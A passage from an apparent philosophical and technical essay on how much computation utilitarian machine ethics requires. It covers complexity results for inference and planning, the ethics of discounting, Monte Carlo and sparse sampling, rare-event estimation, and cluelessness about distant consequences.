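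Scheduling can be very hard even when nothing is left to chance. Stenseke describes a kindergarten with fewer babysitters than children, where the manager must decide which children to watch at each moment and an unwatched child may get into mischief. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1994 that the general version of this problem is PSPACE-hard, even if every child behaves according to fixed rules. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, and computer scientists believe that its hardest problems are harder than any in NP. The proof also shows that telling whether the best schedule achieves anything at all is PSPACE-hard, which rules out a fast method that always gets within a fixed percentage of the best.

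Stenseke then replaces the oracle with a table that lists the probability and value of each outcome. One act in his example has a 0.2 chance of −2 and a 0.8 chance of 4, so its expected utility is −0.4 + 3.2 = 2.8. The work is proportional to the number of acts times the number of outcomes per act, so ten acts with a hundred outcomes each require a thousand multiplications. This calculation covers only the last steps of Feldman's procedure, because somebody has already filled in the table, as in Bob's and Jill's cases.

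### The cost of finding the probabilities

A robot that has to fill in the table itself might use a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a small table that gives its probability for every combination of values of the variables with arrows leading into it. Stenseke draws one for the trolley problem, in which somebody can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. His network has eight yes-or-no variables, including whether it is raining, whether the train operators are stressed, and whether someone pulls the lever. Listing the probability of every combination of the eight variables would take 255 numbers, but this network needs only 22.

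The designer saves storage, but the robot still has to calculate the probabilities it needs from the ones it has. This is easy if the arrows form a simple chain, with each variable depending only on the one before. The robot uses the probabilities for the first variable to calculate those for the second, discards the first set, and repeats this along the chain. The number of operations is roughly the length of the chain times the square of the number of values each variable can take. For twenty yes-or-no variables that is about 80, compared with more than a million combinations of values.

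An arbitrary network may have no such shortcut. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference, which means calculating exact probabilities from a network, is NP-hard. The result holds because a network can represent a satisfiability problem (Huggins, 2013, *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*).

In the nurses' rota problem, each of the thirty nurses has a variable that is "on duty" with probability one half. Each condition has a variable that is true exactly when the rota meets that condition, and a final variable is true exactly when the rota meets them all. The probability that the final variable is true is the number of acceptable rotas divided by 2^30. This probability is zero exactly when no acceptable rota exists, so a fast method for calculating it would also be a fast way to find out whether one exists.

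New evidence can make a tiny probability very large, so a practical robot cannot safely ignore a probability of one in a billion, even though one that small will rarely affect what it should do. Suppose a warning light in a chemical plant comes on for one of two reasons. One is a leak, which happens only if the positions of thirty valves meet a long list of conditions. The other is an electrical fault, which is a thousand times less likely than any one combination of valve positions. Each valve is equally likely to be open or shut, and the robot cannot see them. When the light comes on, the robot has to decide whether to evacuate the plant.

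If at least one combination of positions meets the conditions, the probability of a leak is now above 0.999; otherwise it is zero. The robot needs only a rough estimate of this probability, but even that requires solving a satisfiability problem.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is also NP-hard in general. As Huggins explains, their result covers estimates within either a fixed distance or a fixed ratio of the true probability. It also rules out fast randomised methods that are right with high probability, unless a widely held belief about NP is false. According to *Reasoning with Uncertainty*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, guaranteeing any absolute error below 0.5 is NP-hard in the worst case. A program can guarantee an error of at most 0.5 without doing any inference, by always answering 0.5.

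This limits what a defender of expected utility can conclude from Jackson's case. Jill needed only a very rough estimate because she already knew she was far from certain which drug was the cure. An equally rough estimate would be enough for the robot in the plant, but it has no quick method that produces one for every list of conditions.

However, the proofs rely on networks that contain extreme probabilities. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) states that the hardness result holds for networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0, and gives an efficient randomised method for networks without them. In Huggins's account, the method requires that changing the values of the variables with arrows into a given variable does not multiply the probability of any of its values by too large a factor. The rota network does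 not meet this requirement, because who is on duty completely determines whether a condition is true.

Huggins concludes that determinism makes inference slower, which is surprising because one would expect a world with more chance in it to be harder to reason about. The result is encouraging for a robot that reasons mainly about weak tendencies, such as the effect of diet on health. But a household robot also deals with near-certainties, such as that a telephone without power will not connect and a locked door will not open, so its designer cannot assume that the conditions for fast inference hold.

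### Planning many steps ahead

The table of histories at the start of this section treats each history separately, but different histories often lead to the same situation. A robot that has made tea and then mopped the floor may be in the same situation as if it had mopped first. If so, it can work out the best way to continue once and use the answer for both histories.

A **Markov decision process** is a model that lets a machine calculate expected utility exactly without going through every possible history. It consists of a set of states, the available acts, the probability of moving to each state given the present state and act, and a reward for each move. The next state depends only on the present state and act. A robot with 1,000 states, three acts and two outcomes per act can plan thirty steps ahead by working backwards through 1,000 × 3 × 2 × 30 = 180,000 outcomes. Going through the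 histories one by one would mean considering 2.2 × 10^23.

When Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis published *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), researchers already had polynomial-time methods for finding the best policy, a rule that specifies what to do in each state. The paper showed that dividing this task among many processors most likely cannot speed it up greatly, although it can when outcomes are deterministic. So chance makes planning harder in this setting, though it can still be done in polynomial time.

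The method is efficient because the robot passes back only one number for each state, the expected value of continuing from there. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planner for machines that are uncertain both about outcomes and about which moral theory is right. According to the paper, a moral theory could instead pass back all the information about states and their probabilities, but the amount would then grow exponentially. A designer who wants the machine to consider the full range of possible results, perhaps to avoid a small chance of disaster, may therefore need much more computation. Even with simpler theories, the paper's algorithm is expected to take exponential time and memory, because it compares policies that can each have exponentially many histories.

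The shortcut also requires a manageable number of states. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a home, such as whether the door is locked and whether the man is conscious, produce about a billion states. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports that when the description of a system is much smaller than the system itself, no method can calculate the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the description. Unlike the NP-hardness results, this result does not depend on an unproved assumption.

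The robot must also be able to see which state it is in. The household robot can see that its owner is on the floor but not whether he has had a stroke. It has to judge that from his speech, his ability to lift both arms and his responses to later questions. The best act may depend on the whole sequence of observations, and if each step can produce either of two observations, thirty steps can produce about a billion sequences. The robot can summarise each sequence as a set of probabilities for the possible states, but different sequences may produce different probabilities.

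Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning with partial observation is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. They also showed that a robot most likely cannot carry out the best policy efficiently, even if its manufacturer has done unlimited calculation beforehand. If the robot makes no observations, the problem is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest in NP but probably easier than planning with partial observation. The robot then only has to choose one sequence of acts, rather than plan for everything it might observe.

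Exact calculation remains hard even if the robot is restricted to policies with a short description. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that calculating the expected total reward of a single such policy under partial observation is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. A typical PP problem is to decide whether more than half of the possible runs of a random procedure end in "yes". All the difficulty here comes from taking the average, since the robot has no alternatives to compare.

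These planning results concern a fixed number of steps. Cloos's version of the calculation objection also mentioned consequences "for all time", and for these the problem is harder. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that for planners with partial observation and no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can determine in every case whether any policy has an expected total reward above a given figure.

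Their proof adapts an older result about probabilistic automata, simple machines that change state at random as they read a string of symbols. No algorithm can tell, for every such machine and threshold, whether some string makes the machine accept with a probability above the threshold. Choosing acts for a robot that cannot see its surroundings is much like searching for such a string, with each act as a symbol.

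The exact problem is undecidable even if future rewards count for less the further away they are. Madani and colleagues showed that without discounting, approximation is undecidable as well. If the designer sets a final step and gives the robot finite lists of states, acts and observations, the robot can in principle work through every case, although this may take far too long.

### Hard families and easy cases

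Complexity results describe how the computation needed for the hardest cases in a family grows as the cases get larger. They do not show that a particular robot will meet a hard case. Jill's choice between three drugs belongs to the same family as the warning light and the valves, but a person can solve it on paper. A program may also quickly solve nearly every case it meets in practice and fail only on rare ones, and we cannot learn from a worst-case theorem how rare those are.

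Stenseke notes that many NP-hard problems have methods whose running time grows faster than a polynomial only in some part of the input, so large problems can be manageable if that part stays small. For example, finding the most probable explanation of what the robot has observed, a standard kind of inference, is tractable if the network is close to a simple branching tree.

Conversely, a polynomial-time method may be too slow to use. One that needed n^100 steps would take 2^100 steps, or about 10^30, on an input of size two. Even a fast method may be too slow for a robot that has half a second to catch a falling child.

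The amount of computation also depends on how the programmer implements the method. In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Stenseke and Balkenius (2022) tested programs in a simulated world of ten recurring situations, where each act had a fixed value between −40 and +40. One program tried every act, recorded the values, and searched through all of them for the best each time the situation recurred. Another searched once per situation and stored the best act. Both ended up choosing the best acts, but the second used a twentieth of the computation.

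That saving depended on the same ten situations recurring with the same consequences. It also depended on the programs being able to try every act, which is unacceptable if one of the acts is giving a patient the wrong drug. The 1987 result about calculation in advance shows that designers most likely cannot expect similar savings in every partially observed world.

Researchers have reached different conclusions about how much computation utilitarian reasoning requires because they analysed different tasks. Stenseke and Balkenius report that Reynolds (2005) found that evaluating acts takes exponential time in the worst case, and that Lindner and colleagues (2020) found that the utilitarian evaluation of action plans is PSPACE-complete. These two results are compatible, because a computer can solve any PSPACE problem in exponential time, although Stenseke and Balkenius describe the earlier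 results as conflicting.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. He concentrates on exact solutions, partly because anyone who accepts an approximate one must say how close to the best is close enough. His argument is convincing against a machine meant to find the best act in every situation it could face. It does not rule out a robot that finds the best act in a small set of situations, such as those in Cloos's laboratory, provided its designers have described those situations correctly.

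That condition can be hard to meet, as Stenseke also recognises. Suppose a designer leaves out the arrow from "takes blood thinners" to "bleeds after a blow to the head" to make the network easier to compute. The robot can then calculate exact probabilities in a fraction of a second, but they will be wrong for a man who takes blood thinners and has just hit his head.

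## How horizons, discounting and sampling make the calculation finite

When an exact calculation is impractical, the designer has to leave something out. Stenseke describes this as an uncomfortable trade-off between the ideal and the feasible, and how uncomfortable it is depends on what the designer leaves out. The machine can ignore whatever its acts do not change. It can give consequences less weight the later they occur, so that the most distant ones hardly matter, or examine a random sample of futures instead of all of them. It can also use a learned estimate for the futures it does not examine.

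### Ignoring what no act can change

A choice depends only on the differences between the options. Suppose the household robot has found its owner on the floor, and nothing it does in the next hour will affect anyone in the next town. Adding the well-being of everyone in that town to the total for each act would raise every total by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. The robot can therefore skip the addition without treating those people as less important than its owner.

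Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018) proved a version of this for Markov decision processes in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*. They divide the state of the world into a part that the machine's acts can influence and an *exogenous* part whose changes don't depend on what the machine does. If the reward is the sum of a term that depends only on the exogenous part and a term for everything else, the machine can drop the first term, because any policy that is best for the remaining reward is also best for the whole.

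The machine leaves exogenous rewards out of the calculation, but it may still need to include exogenous facts. For example, the robot cannot affect whether it is snowing. The neighbours' children will enjoy the snow equally whichever act the robot chooses, so the calculation omits their pleasure. It includes the snow itself because snow slows the ambulance.

Dropping a reward can also save work when the robot estimates a plan's value by simulating it many times. The number of runs required by Dietterich and colleagues' bound is proportional to the variance of the total reward. If the well-being of the owner and each of 1,000 neighbours varies independently and by the same amount, including the neighbours multiplies the required runs by 1,001. But if the exogenous part tends to be high when the rest is low, the two partly cancel, and the full total may vary less than the part the robot keeps.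 Dropping the exogenous part therefore reduces the bound only if its variance is greater than −2 times its covariance with the rest.

If a machine's utility is not a sum of rewards, people whom its choice does not affect can change that choice. At the dam, a machine that maximised the square root of the number saved chose the safe gate, which saves 900 people, over a 1 per cent chance of saving 100,000. Now suppose it maximises the square root of the number of people alive, and a million people live out of reach of the flood. The safe gate scores √1,000,900, or about 1,000.45, and the gamble scores 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × √1,100,000, or about 1,000.49. The machine now chooses the gamble, only because it has counted a million people whom neither gate affects. A utilitarian machine that is neutral about risk to the total avoids this problem, because its utility is a plain sum.

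The other assumption is that the acts do not affect the exogenous part. This is plausible for the next town over an hour, but much less plausible over fifty years, since a man who survives a stroke may go on to employ people there or marry one of them. Dietterich and colleagues give algorithms that search records of past acts for variables whose next value the act does not help to predict. The algorithms have to tolerate a small amount of dependence, so they could miss an influence that is too weak to notice in one step but builds up over many. A designer who labels the next town exogenous for all time assumes that the acts' long-run effects there are equal. It is harder to determine whether unknown distant effects do cancel out.

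### Giving later consequences less weight

Ignoring what stays the same may still leave an endless list of things that differ. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, write the consequentialist's choice as a sum over time in which a discount factor reduces the weight of each later step. With g for the discount factor and v_t for the value of the world at step t, the machine picks the act with the highest

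Σ_t g^t · E[v_t | a]

where t runs from 0 without end. If g is 0, only the immediate result counts. If g is 1, all times count equally.

For any g below 1, the robot can calculate in advance how much it could lose by stopping. Suppose the value of a single step always lies between −R and R. A robot that counts the first H steps and ignores the rest leaves out at most

g^H R + g^(H+1) R + g^(H+2) R + … = g^H R (1 + g + g² + …) = g^H R / (1 − g)

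The last step uses the fact that the endless sum 1 + g + g² + … equals 1/(1 − g). To keep the omission below some permitted error, the designer makes H large enough for g^H R / (1 − g) to fall below it. With R = 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, the horizons are:

| Discount factor | Combined weight of all steps | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 104 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 688 |
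| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,206 |
| 1 | infinite | no finite number is enough |

If each step is a day, a discount factor of 0.95 lets the robot ignore everything after about three and a half months, and 0.999 lets it ignore everything after about 25 years. The bound applies to each act separately. When the robot compares two acts, the ignored future could be as good as possible for one and as bad as possible for the other, so the comparison can be wrong by up to twice the permitted error, or 0.2. If one act is ahead by more than that at the horizon, nothing beyond it can reverse the order.

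R has to limit the value of every future step, however distant. If value grows in proportion to a population that increases by 1 per cent a year, and the discount factor g is 0.995 a year, each year's discounted value is 1.01 × 0.995 ≈ 1.005 times the previous year's. The sum then grows without limit even though g is below 1.

A finite calculation can still be far too long. In the earlier example with three acts and two outcomes per act, 104 steps produce 6^104 histories, or about 8 × 10^80. Discounting addresses the "for all time" part of the objection Cloos reported, but the robot still needs another way to handle what happens before the horizon.

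### Discounting people because they live later

A utilitarian machine is supposed to count everyone equally, but a discount factor seems to make the happiness of people who live later count for less. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1907) held in *The Methods of Ethics* that, from a universal point of view, the time at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness. The mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination.

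Even a low discount rate eventually makes future utility count for very little. Ramsey's example was a rate of about 0.7 per cent a year, at which utility now is worth twice as much as utility in a hundred years. After a thousand years the weight is 1/1,024. A machine with this discount would spare one person an hour of pain today in preference to sparing a thousand people an hour each in a thousand years. Card and Smith compare this to valuing a life less because the person lives far away. They add that we may have a greater responsibility towards future people than towards present ones, because future people cannot yet speak up for their own interests.

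Ramsey found a way to compare some endless futures without discounting. He assumed that there is a highest rate of enjoyment that a community can reach or approach, which he called Bliss, and he added up how far each plan falls short of it. Suppose Bliss is 8 units a year. One plan gives 4 units a year for five years and then Bliss for ever, so it falls short by 20. Another gives 2 units a year for three years and then Bliss for ever, so it falls short by 18. The second plan is better by 2, although both contain an infinite amount of enjoyment. This is another case of dropping what is the same under every option, since the two futures are identical after the fifth year. The method works only if the plans reach Bliss, or approach it quickly enough for the shortfall to stay finite. Ramsey also had to assume that the community lasts for ever with the same number of people and that no disaster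 destroys its savings.

Refusing to discount can require large sacrifices from people alive now. In Ramsey's illustration, a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300. He acknowledged that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

The usual reply is that a discount factor can represent the risk that the world will end, rather than a preference for earlier people. If the world continues from each step to the next with probability g, and nothing has any value after it ends, then the world still exists at step t with probability g^t. The expected value of step t is therefore g^t times the value it would have if the world lasted that long. A machine that adds up these expected values uses the same formula as discounting but gives equal weight to everybody who will exist. Sidgwick's principle allows for something similar, since it makes an exception where effects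 on posterity, or even posterity's existence, are more uncertain.

This argument supports some discounting, but it is a poor defence of the discounts that make planning take little computation. If the daily factor of 0.999 were the world's daily chance of survival, the world would have a 31 per cent chance of ending within a year. With a factor of 0.95, it would last twenty days on average. A designer who thinks the annual risk is one in a thousand should use 0.999 per *year*, which makes the horizon in the table 9,206 years.

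The defence also requires that the machine's acts do not alter the chance of survival. An act's most important effect may be to make a fatal disaster less likely, and a single discount factor for every act leaves that effect out. Ramsey thought the most serious factor he had neglected was that wars and earthquakes might destroy people's savings. He did not think a low rate of interest could adequately represent this risk, because such disasters destroy the savings themselves as well as the interest.

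Card and Smith give a more practical reason for discounting. Prediction gets harder the further ahead a machine looks, because the number of possible worlds grows exponentially and small errors about the present lead to large errors later. They think this makes discounting hard to avoid in practice, even though the moral case for it is weak. But the probabilities in an expected-utility calculation already represent this uncertainty. If an act is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 10 of harm in a century, its expected effect is zero without any discount. A badly sealed barrel of poison, however, may be quite likely to leak within two hundred years, and a machine that discounts every distant effect at the same rate will ignore that leak too.

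A discount is easier to justify when the difference between the acts' effects fades over time. A floor will be dirty next week whether or not the robot mops it today. If that difference shrinks by 5 per cent a day, the robot can discount by the same rate for the chores that Cloos planned for his first robot. It cannot use that rate for whether its owner dies, because that difference does not fade.

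Ramsey also showed why a machine that values good less only because it comes later has to discount at a constant rate. Suppose a machine cuts the weight of a good by half for the first year of delay and by 10 per cent for each further year. It compares 10 units of good in ten years with 15 units in eleven. It now prefers the later good, because 15 units in year eleven are equivalent to 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 units in year ten. When year ten arrives, the wait for the later good is a first year of delay, which halves its value to 7.5, so the machine abandons its plan without having learned anything new. The machine does not reverse its preference in this way if the discount represents a danger tied to particular dates, because the chance of surviving from year ten to year eleven is the same whichever year the machine calculates it in.

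### Sampling the possible futures

Once the robot has a horizon, it can estimate a plan's expected utility by sampling. It simulates the plan many times, draws outcomes at random according to their probabilities, and averages the resulting utilities. This is called **Monte Carlo estimation**.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit on how wrong the average is likely to be. If every result lies between 0 and 1 and the n runs are independent, the probability that the average differs from the true expectation by e or more is at most

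2 · exp(−2ne²)

For an error of 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, the robot needs enough runs, n, that 2 · exp(−2n × 0.0025) is at most 0.05. This gives n ≥ ln(40)/0.005 = 737.8, so 738 runs are enough. The number of possible histories does not appear in the calculation, so 738 runs are enough both for a ten-step plan with 1,024 possible histories and for a thirty-step plan with a billion.

Sampling reduces the work that chance adds, but not the number of plans. For 95 per cent confidence that the robot's estimates for *all* 59,049 ten-step plans are within 0.05, the inequality requires 2,936 runs of each plan, or about 173 million in total. The exact calculation covered only 60 million histories. Sampling takes less computation than the exact method when plans are longer or each act has many possible outcomes.

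Greater accuracy also requires more runs. The number is proportional to the square of the ratio between the scale and the permitted error, so an error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs, or 73,778 for an error of 0.005. Choosing how many runs are worth the computation is a separate decision.

Running a bad simulator more times does not correct its errors. If the overconfident robot in Jill's position had sampled from its own beliefs, more samples would only have brought its estimate for drug B closer to the same mistaken figure.

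### Sparse sampling

A robot that chooses each act after seeing the results of the last one has to combine sampling with the search for the best act. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, showed how it can do this even if the number of possible states is infinite. The robot needs only a simulator that takes a state and an act and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. It then proceeds as follows:

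1. From the present state, run the simulator C times for each of the k available acts.
2. From each state that comes up, run it C times for each act again, and repeat this down to a depth of H steps.
3. Give the states at the bottom a value of 0.
4. Work back to the top. The value of an act is its reward plus g times the average value of its C sampled next states, and the value of a state is that of its best act.

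In the notation of *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025), the estimate for act *a* in state *s* with d steps to go is

Q_d(s, a) = r(s, a) + g · (1/C) · Σ_i V_(d−1)(s_i)

where s_1 to s_C are the sampled next states and V_(d−1) is the value of the best act with d − 1 steps left.

The tree of samples may contain only a tiny fraction of the possible histories. Kearns and colleagues explain that a small sample gives a very poor estimate of the probabilities of the next states but a good estimate of their average value. The choice depends only on that average, so C need not increase with the number of states.

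The number of simulator calls is proportional to (kC)^H, where k is the number of acts, C is the number of samples for each act, and H is the number of steps. With three acts and ten samples for each, looking five steps ahead takes 30^5 = 24.3 million calls, which a computer can make easily. Ten steps take about 5.9 × 10^14 calls, or nearly a week at a billion calls a second. The robot's work no longer depends on the number of states, but it still grows exponentially with the horizon.

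The settings that guarantee a good choice require much more computation. Suppose the robot has three acts, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of only 0.5, and that its policy must come within 0.1 of the best. The theorem then requires a depth of nine steps and about 28 million samples for each act at every point in the tree, or on the order of 10^71 samples in total. The theorem proves that the amount of sampling need not grow with the number of states, but nobody could run the method with these settings, so a designer would have to use far smaller values and give up the guarantee.

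Kearns and colleagues also proved that no method with access only to a simulator can avoid exponential growth in every case. A door with a numeric lock illustrates their argument. At each of thirty steps the robot presses 0 or 1, and only one sequence opens the door. The simulator returns a reward of zero for every press until the right sequence is complete, so partial sequences contain no clues. The robot has to try a large share of the 2^30 sequences, slightly more than a billion, to have a good chance of finding the right one. The lock involves no chance, so the difficulty comes from having no information about where the reward is.

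Many situations are easier to plan for than this lock. If different acts often lead to the same states, the robot can merge the duplicates, so with only N states within reach, no level of the tree is wider than N. Because discounting makes distant errors less important, the robot can also take fewer samples at deeper levels, and one such scheme reduces the running time to its square root. *Monte Carlo \*-Minimax Search* (2013) describes later versions that take more samples of promising acts, or skip acts once upper and lower bounds rule them out. The popular family of methods called Monte Carlo tree search also builds its tree gradually, sampling mostly from the branches that look best so far. Such methods can save a great deal of computation, but in the worst case they too may need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the depth, as Lev-Yehudi and Indelman (2026) point out in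 *Graph Sparse Sampling*.

Lev-Yehudi and Indelman's own method avoids branching. At each step, their planner draws one shared set of next states and evaluates every act against all of them. It weights each state by the probability that the act leads there, divided by the probability that the planner draws it. With thirty steps, 1,000 states per step and three acts per state, the planner makes at most 1,000 × 3 × 1,000 × 30 = 90 million comparisons, and doubling the number of steps doubles that maximum. They proved that the number of samples needed for a given accuracy can grow polynomially with the horizon. In simulated control tasks, the planner matched or beat the tree-based methods they tested, often in less time.

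The proof requires, among other things, that different acts lead to enough of the same future states for those states to be informative about all the acts. Steering a vehicle slightly left or slightly right may satisfy this, because random disturbances could take it to much the same places. The door lock does not, since each press leads to exactly one state and no other press leads there. The result is therefore compatible with Kearns and colleagues' proof, and looking for this overlap helps a designer judge whether the result applies to a problem.

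### Estimating the rest of the future

Sparse sampling assigns zero value to everything after the last step it examines. A chess player who looks four moves ahead does better, because she judges whether the final position is good. A robot can do the same if it has learned, from experience or simulations, roughly how much value tends to follow each kind of state.

Kearns and colleagues note that such estimates can replace the zeros at the bottom of the tree, and that the resulting guarantee depends on the *largest* error among them. Averaging the values of several states, or choosing the best of several acts, cannot increase the largest error, and each step back towards the present multiplies it by g. An error of at most D at depth H therefore changes the values at the top by at most g^H · D.

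With R = 1 and g = 0.95, the future after the horizon could be worth up to 20. A robot that counts it as zero could therefore be wrong by 20, and has to look 104 steps ahead to reduce the error to 0.1. If it has an estimate that is never wrong by more than 1, it needs only 45 steps. If the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.1, the robot only needs to compare the states that its acts lead to. But if g is 1, looking further ahead does not shrink the error, and the robot's choice is only as good as its estimate of everything after the horizon.

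The "never" condition is hard to satisfy. A robot can test its estimates in common states and find them accurate on average, but the guarantee depends on the worst state, which the robot may have hardly ever encountered. Searching for the best act makes this worse, because the robot tends to choose states whose value it has overestimated. Suppose three acts lead to states worth 10 each, and the robot estimates their values as 8, 10 and 12. It picks the third and gets 2 less than it expected. That mistake is harmless because the states are equally good, but the robot would also pick the third if it were a disaster wrongly valued at 12.

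Card and Smith raise a more basic doubt for utilitarians. People's well-being may depend on fine details of their situation, so even estimating total well-being in one state of the world might be infeasible. A game-playing program can check its estimates against the win or loss at the end of each game, but a robot that estimates all the well-being that will ever follow from a state has no final result to check against.

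### The disaster that the samples miss

Suppose the household robot can dry the tea towels on a rail or over the stove. The stove is quicker, which is worth 5 units to the owner, but it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a fire that would lose 1,000,000 units. The risk of fire lowers the stove's expected utility by 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10 units. The stove's expected utility is therefore −5, compared with 0 for the rail, so the robot should use the rail.

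If the robot estimates this from 738 simulated runs, the probability that none contains a fire is 0.99999^738, or about 99.3 per cent. In that case, it estimates the stove's expected utility at 5 and chooses the stove. In the remaining 0.7 per cent of cases, at least one run contains a fire, which lowers the estimate by at least 1,000,000/738, or about 1,355. Estimates from samples of this size average out to the correct value of −5, but no single estimate is close to it.

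Hoeffding's inequality still holds here, but the error it allows grows in proportion to the width of the scale. With 738 runs, the guaranteed error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 50,000 on a scale a million units wide. Guaranteeing an error of at most 5 on the wider scale would take about 74 billion runs. If the robot knew how rare fires are, it would need fewer, but still about 1.6 million to come within 5 units roughly 95 per cent of the time. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar figure, on the order of a million samples for an event with a probability of about 1 in 100,000.

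If drying towels over a stove causes a fire once in 100,000 times, a single household might do it for a lifetime without a fire. But if ten thousand robots each do it once a day, they will cause a fire every ten days on average. Liu and colleagues make the same point about language models, the programs behind chatbots. They cite a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that rate, a harmful reply with a probability of one in a million would occur about 2,500 times a day.

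Learned estimates can have the same gap. If the robot learns the value of hanging towels over the stove from 100,000 recorded evenings, there is a 37 per cent chance that the records contain no fire.

One remedy is **importance sampling**, in which the robot simulates the dangerous outcome more often than it really happens and then corrects for the difference. If half of its simulated runs end in a fire, each fire gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, so it counts as a loss of 20 instead of 1,000,000, and the average loss per run is close to the correct figure of 10. With 738 runs, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.37, which is small enough to choose the rail. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested a version that searches for inputs likely to produce the rare output. In small language models it did better than extrapolating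 from the model's internal scores, and both did better than plain sampling.

Another approach divides the disaster into stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes methods that write a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. Suppose a fire requires five stages in a row, such as scorching and then smouldering, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of following the one before. The robot can estimate each chance from a modest number of runs and multiply the estimates.

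Liu and colleagues' method also follows runs that seem headed for trouble. When a towel starts to scorch in one of the robot's simulations, the robot could split that run into ten copies, each with a tenth of the original weight, and spend less computation on runs where nothing is going wrong. Liu and colleagues proved that the estimate is correct on average however the program groups its runs, although poor grouping makes it less efficient. They worked with language models, where the signs of trouble come from the model's internal activity partway through a reply.

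All these methods require the designer to have some idea of where the danger lies. The designer must have thought of fires to make half the runs end in one, and must know that scorching comes before burning to split runs at the first scorch mark. Importance sampling is correct on average only if the altered simulation can produce every outcome that matters. If towels never catch fire in the simulator, the robot will keep choosing the stove however it distributes its samples.

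## Distant consequences and expectations that have no value

A designer who refuses to give less weight to people who live later still has to end the calculation at some future date. The usual justification is that nothing after that date would change the choice, either because an act's effects die away or because the unknown good effects cancel the unknown bad ones. If that is right, the machine can ignore the far future without treating anyone in it as less important.

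### Effects that do not fade

*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) recounts that Moore and Smart both thought an act's effects die away. Moore tentatively suggested that an act first makes a large change in a small area, and that in time only "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area" remain. He thought that without some such defence, our judgements of right and wrong could not claim to be even probable. Smart was more confident. He compared remote consequences to the furthest ripples on a pond and concluded that we do not normally need to consider them.

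This describes a mopped floor well, but not an act that affects who is born. James Lenman's objection to consequentialism in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) rests on such acts. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out his reasoning. Many of the most important acts, such as killing someone, change who will later exist, and many trivial acts help cause acts that do so. Both kinds therefore have enormous consequences that nobody can trace, and the foreseeable ones are a tiny part of the total.

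In Greaves's example of such a chain, someone stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and they delay others in turn. Some of these people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is very likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg. The child who is born will do many things that the other child would not have done, and most of those differences matter more than helping the old lady cross. The number of people whose existence depends on the original act also grows with each generation, so the effects do not fade as ripples do. The household robot starts the same kind of chain when it calls an ambulance and drivers pull over.

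### Cancelling in fact and cancelling in expectation

Large numbers of later effects usually cancel only in part, and their sum can still be far from zero. Suppose an act has a near benefit of 1 and a million later effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1 and independent of the rest. The sum of the later effects is, on average, about 800 away from zero, and the chance that it is exactly zero is less than one in a thousand. The act therefore has only about a 50.04 per cent chance of a positive total. With more effects, that chance gets closer to 50 per cent, because the typical size of the sum grows with the square root of their number.

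The law of large numbers does not help here, because it concerns the average effect, while a utilitarian adds up the effects, and their total moves away from zero as the average approaches it. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act has better actual consequences than another. A machine told to maximise realised utility would be close to guessing even when choosing between calling an ambulance and continuing to mop.

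Expected utility gives a different answer because each later effect in the same example has an expectation of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. A million of them also have an expectation of zero, so the act's expected utility is 1. Greaves applies this reasoning to real acts by pairing possibilities. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but so might not helping her. If every such story has an equally plausible counterpart with the two acts exchanged, the stories contribute nothing to the difference in expected utility between the acts.

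The argument requires the robot to estimate only that difference. Greaves uses this point to answer Feldman's complaint that expected utilities are even harder to find than actual ones. She says the complaint assumes that one must know both totals to know which is larger. A person can tell which of two people on the same staircase is higher up without knowing the height of the building.

Repeating such an act can bring the realised total into line with the expected one. In the example, the later effects of one act have a standard deviation of 1,000. After about 2.7 million such acts with independent effects, there is a 95 per cent chance that the total is positive. Ten thousand robots that each performed one act a day would reach that number in nine months, though the distant effects would take centuries to arrive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Joanna Burch-Brown's suggestion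 that the long-run effects of applying a procedure repeatedly may be easier to predict than those of applying it once. But if the later effects are even slightly good or bad on average, repetition multiplies that average too.

### Whether ignorance justifies equal probabilities

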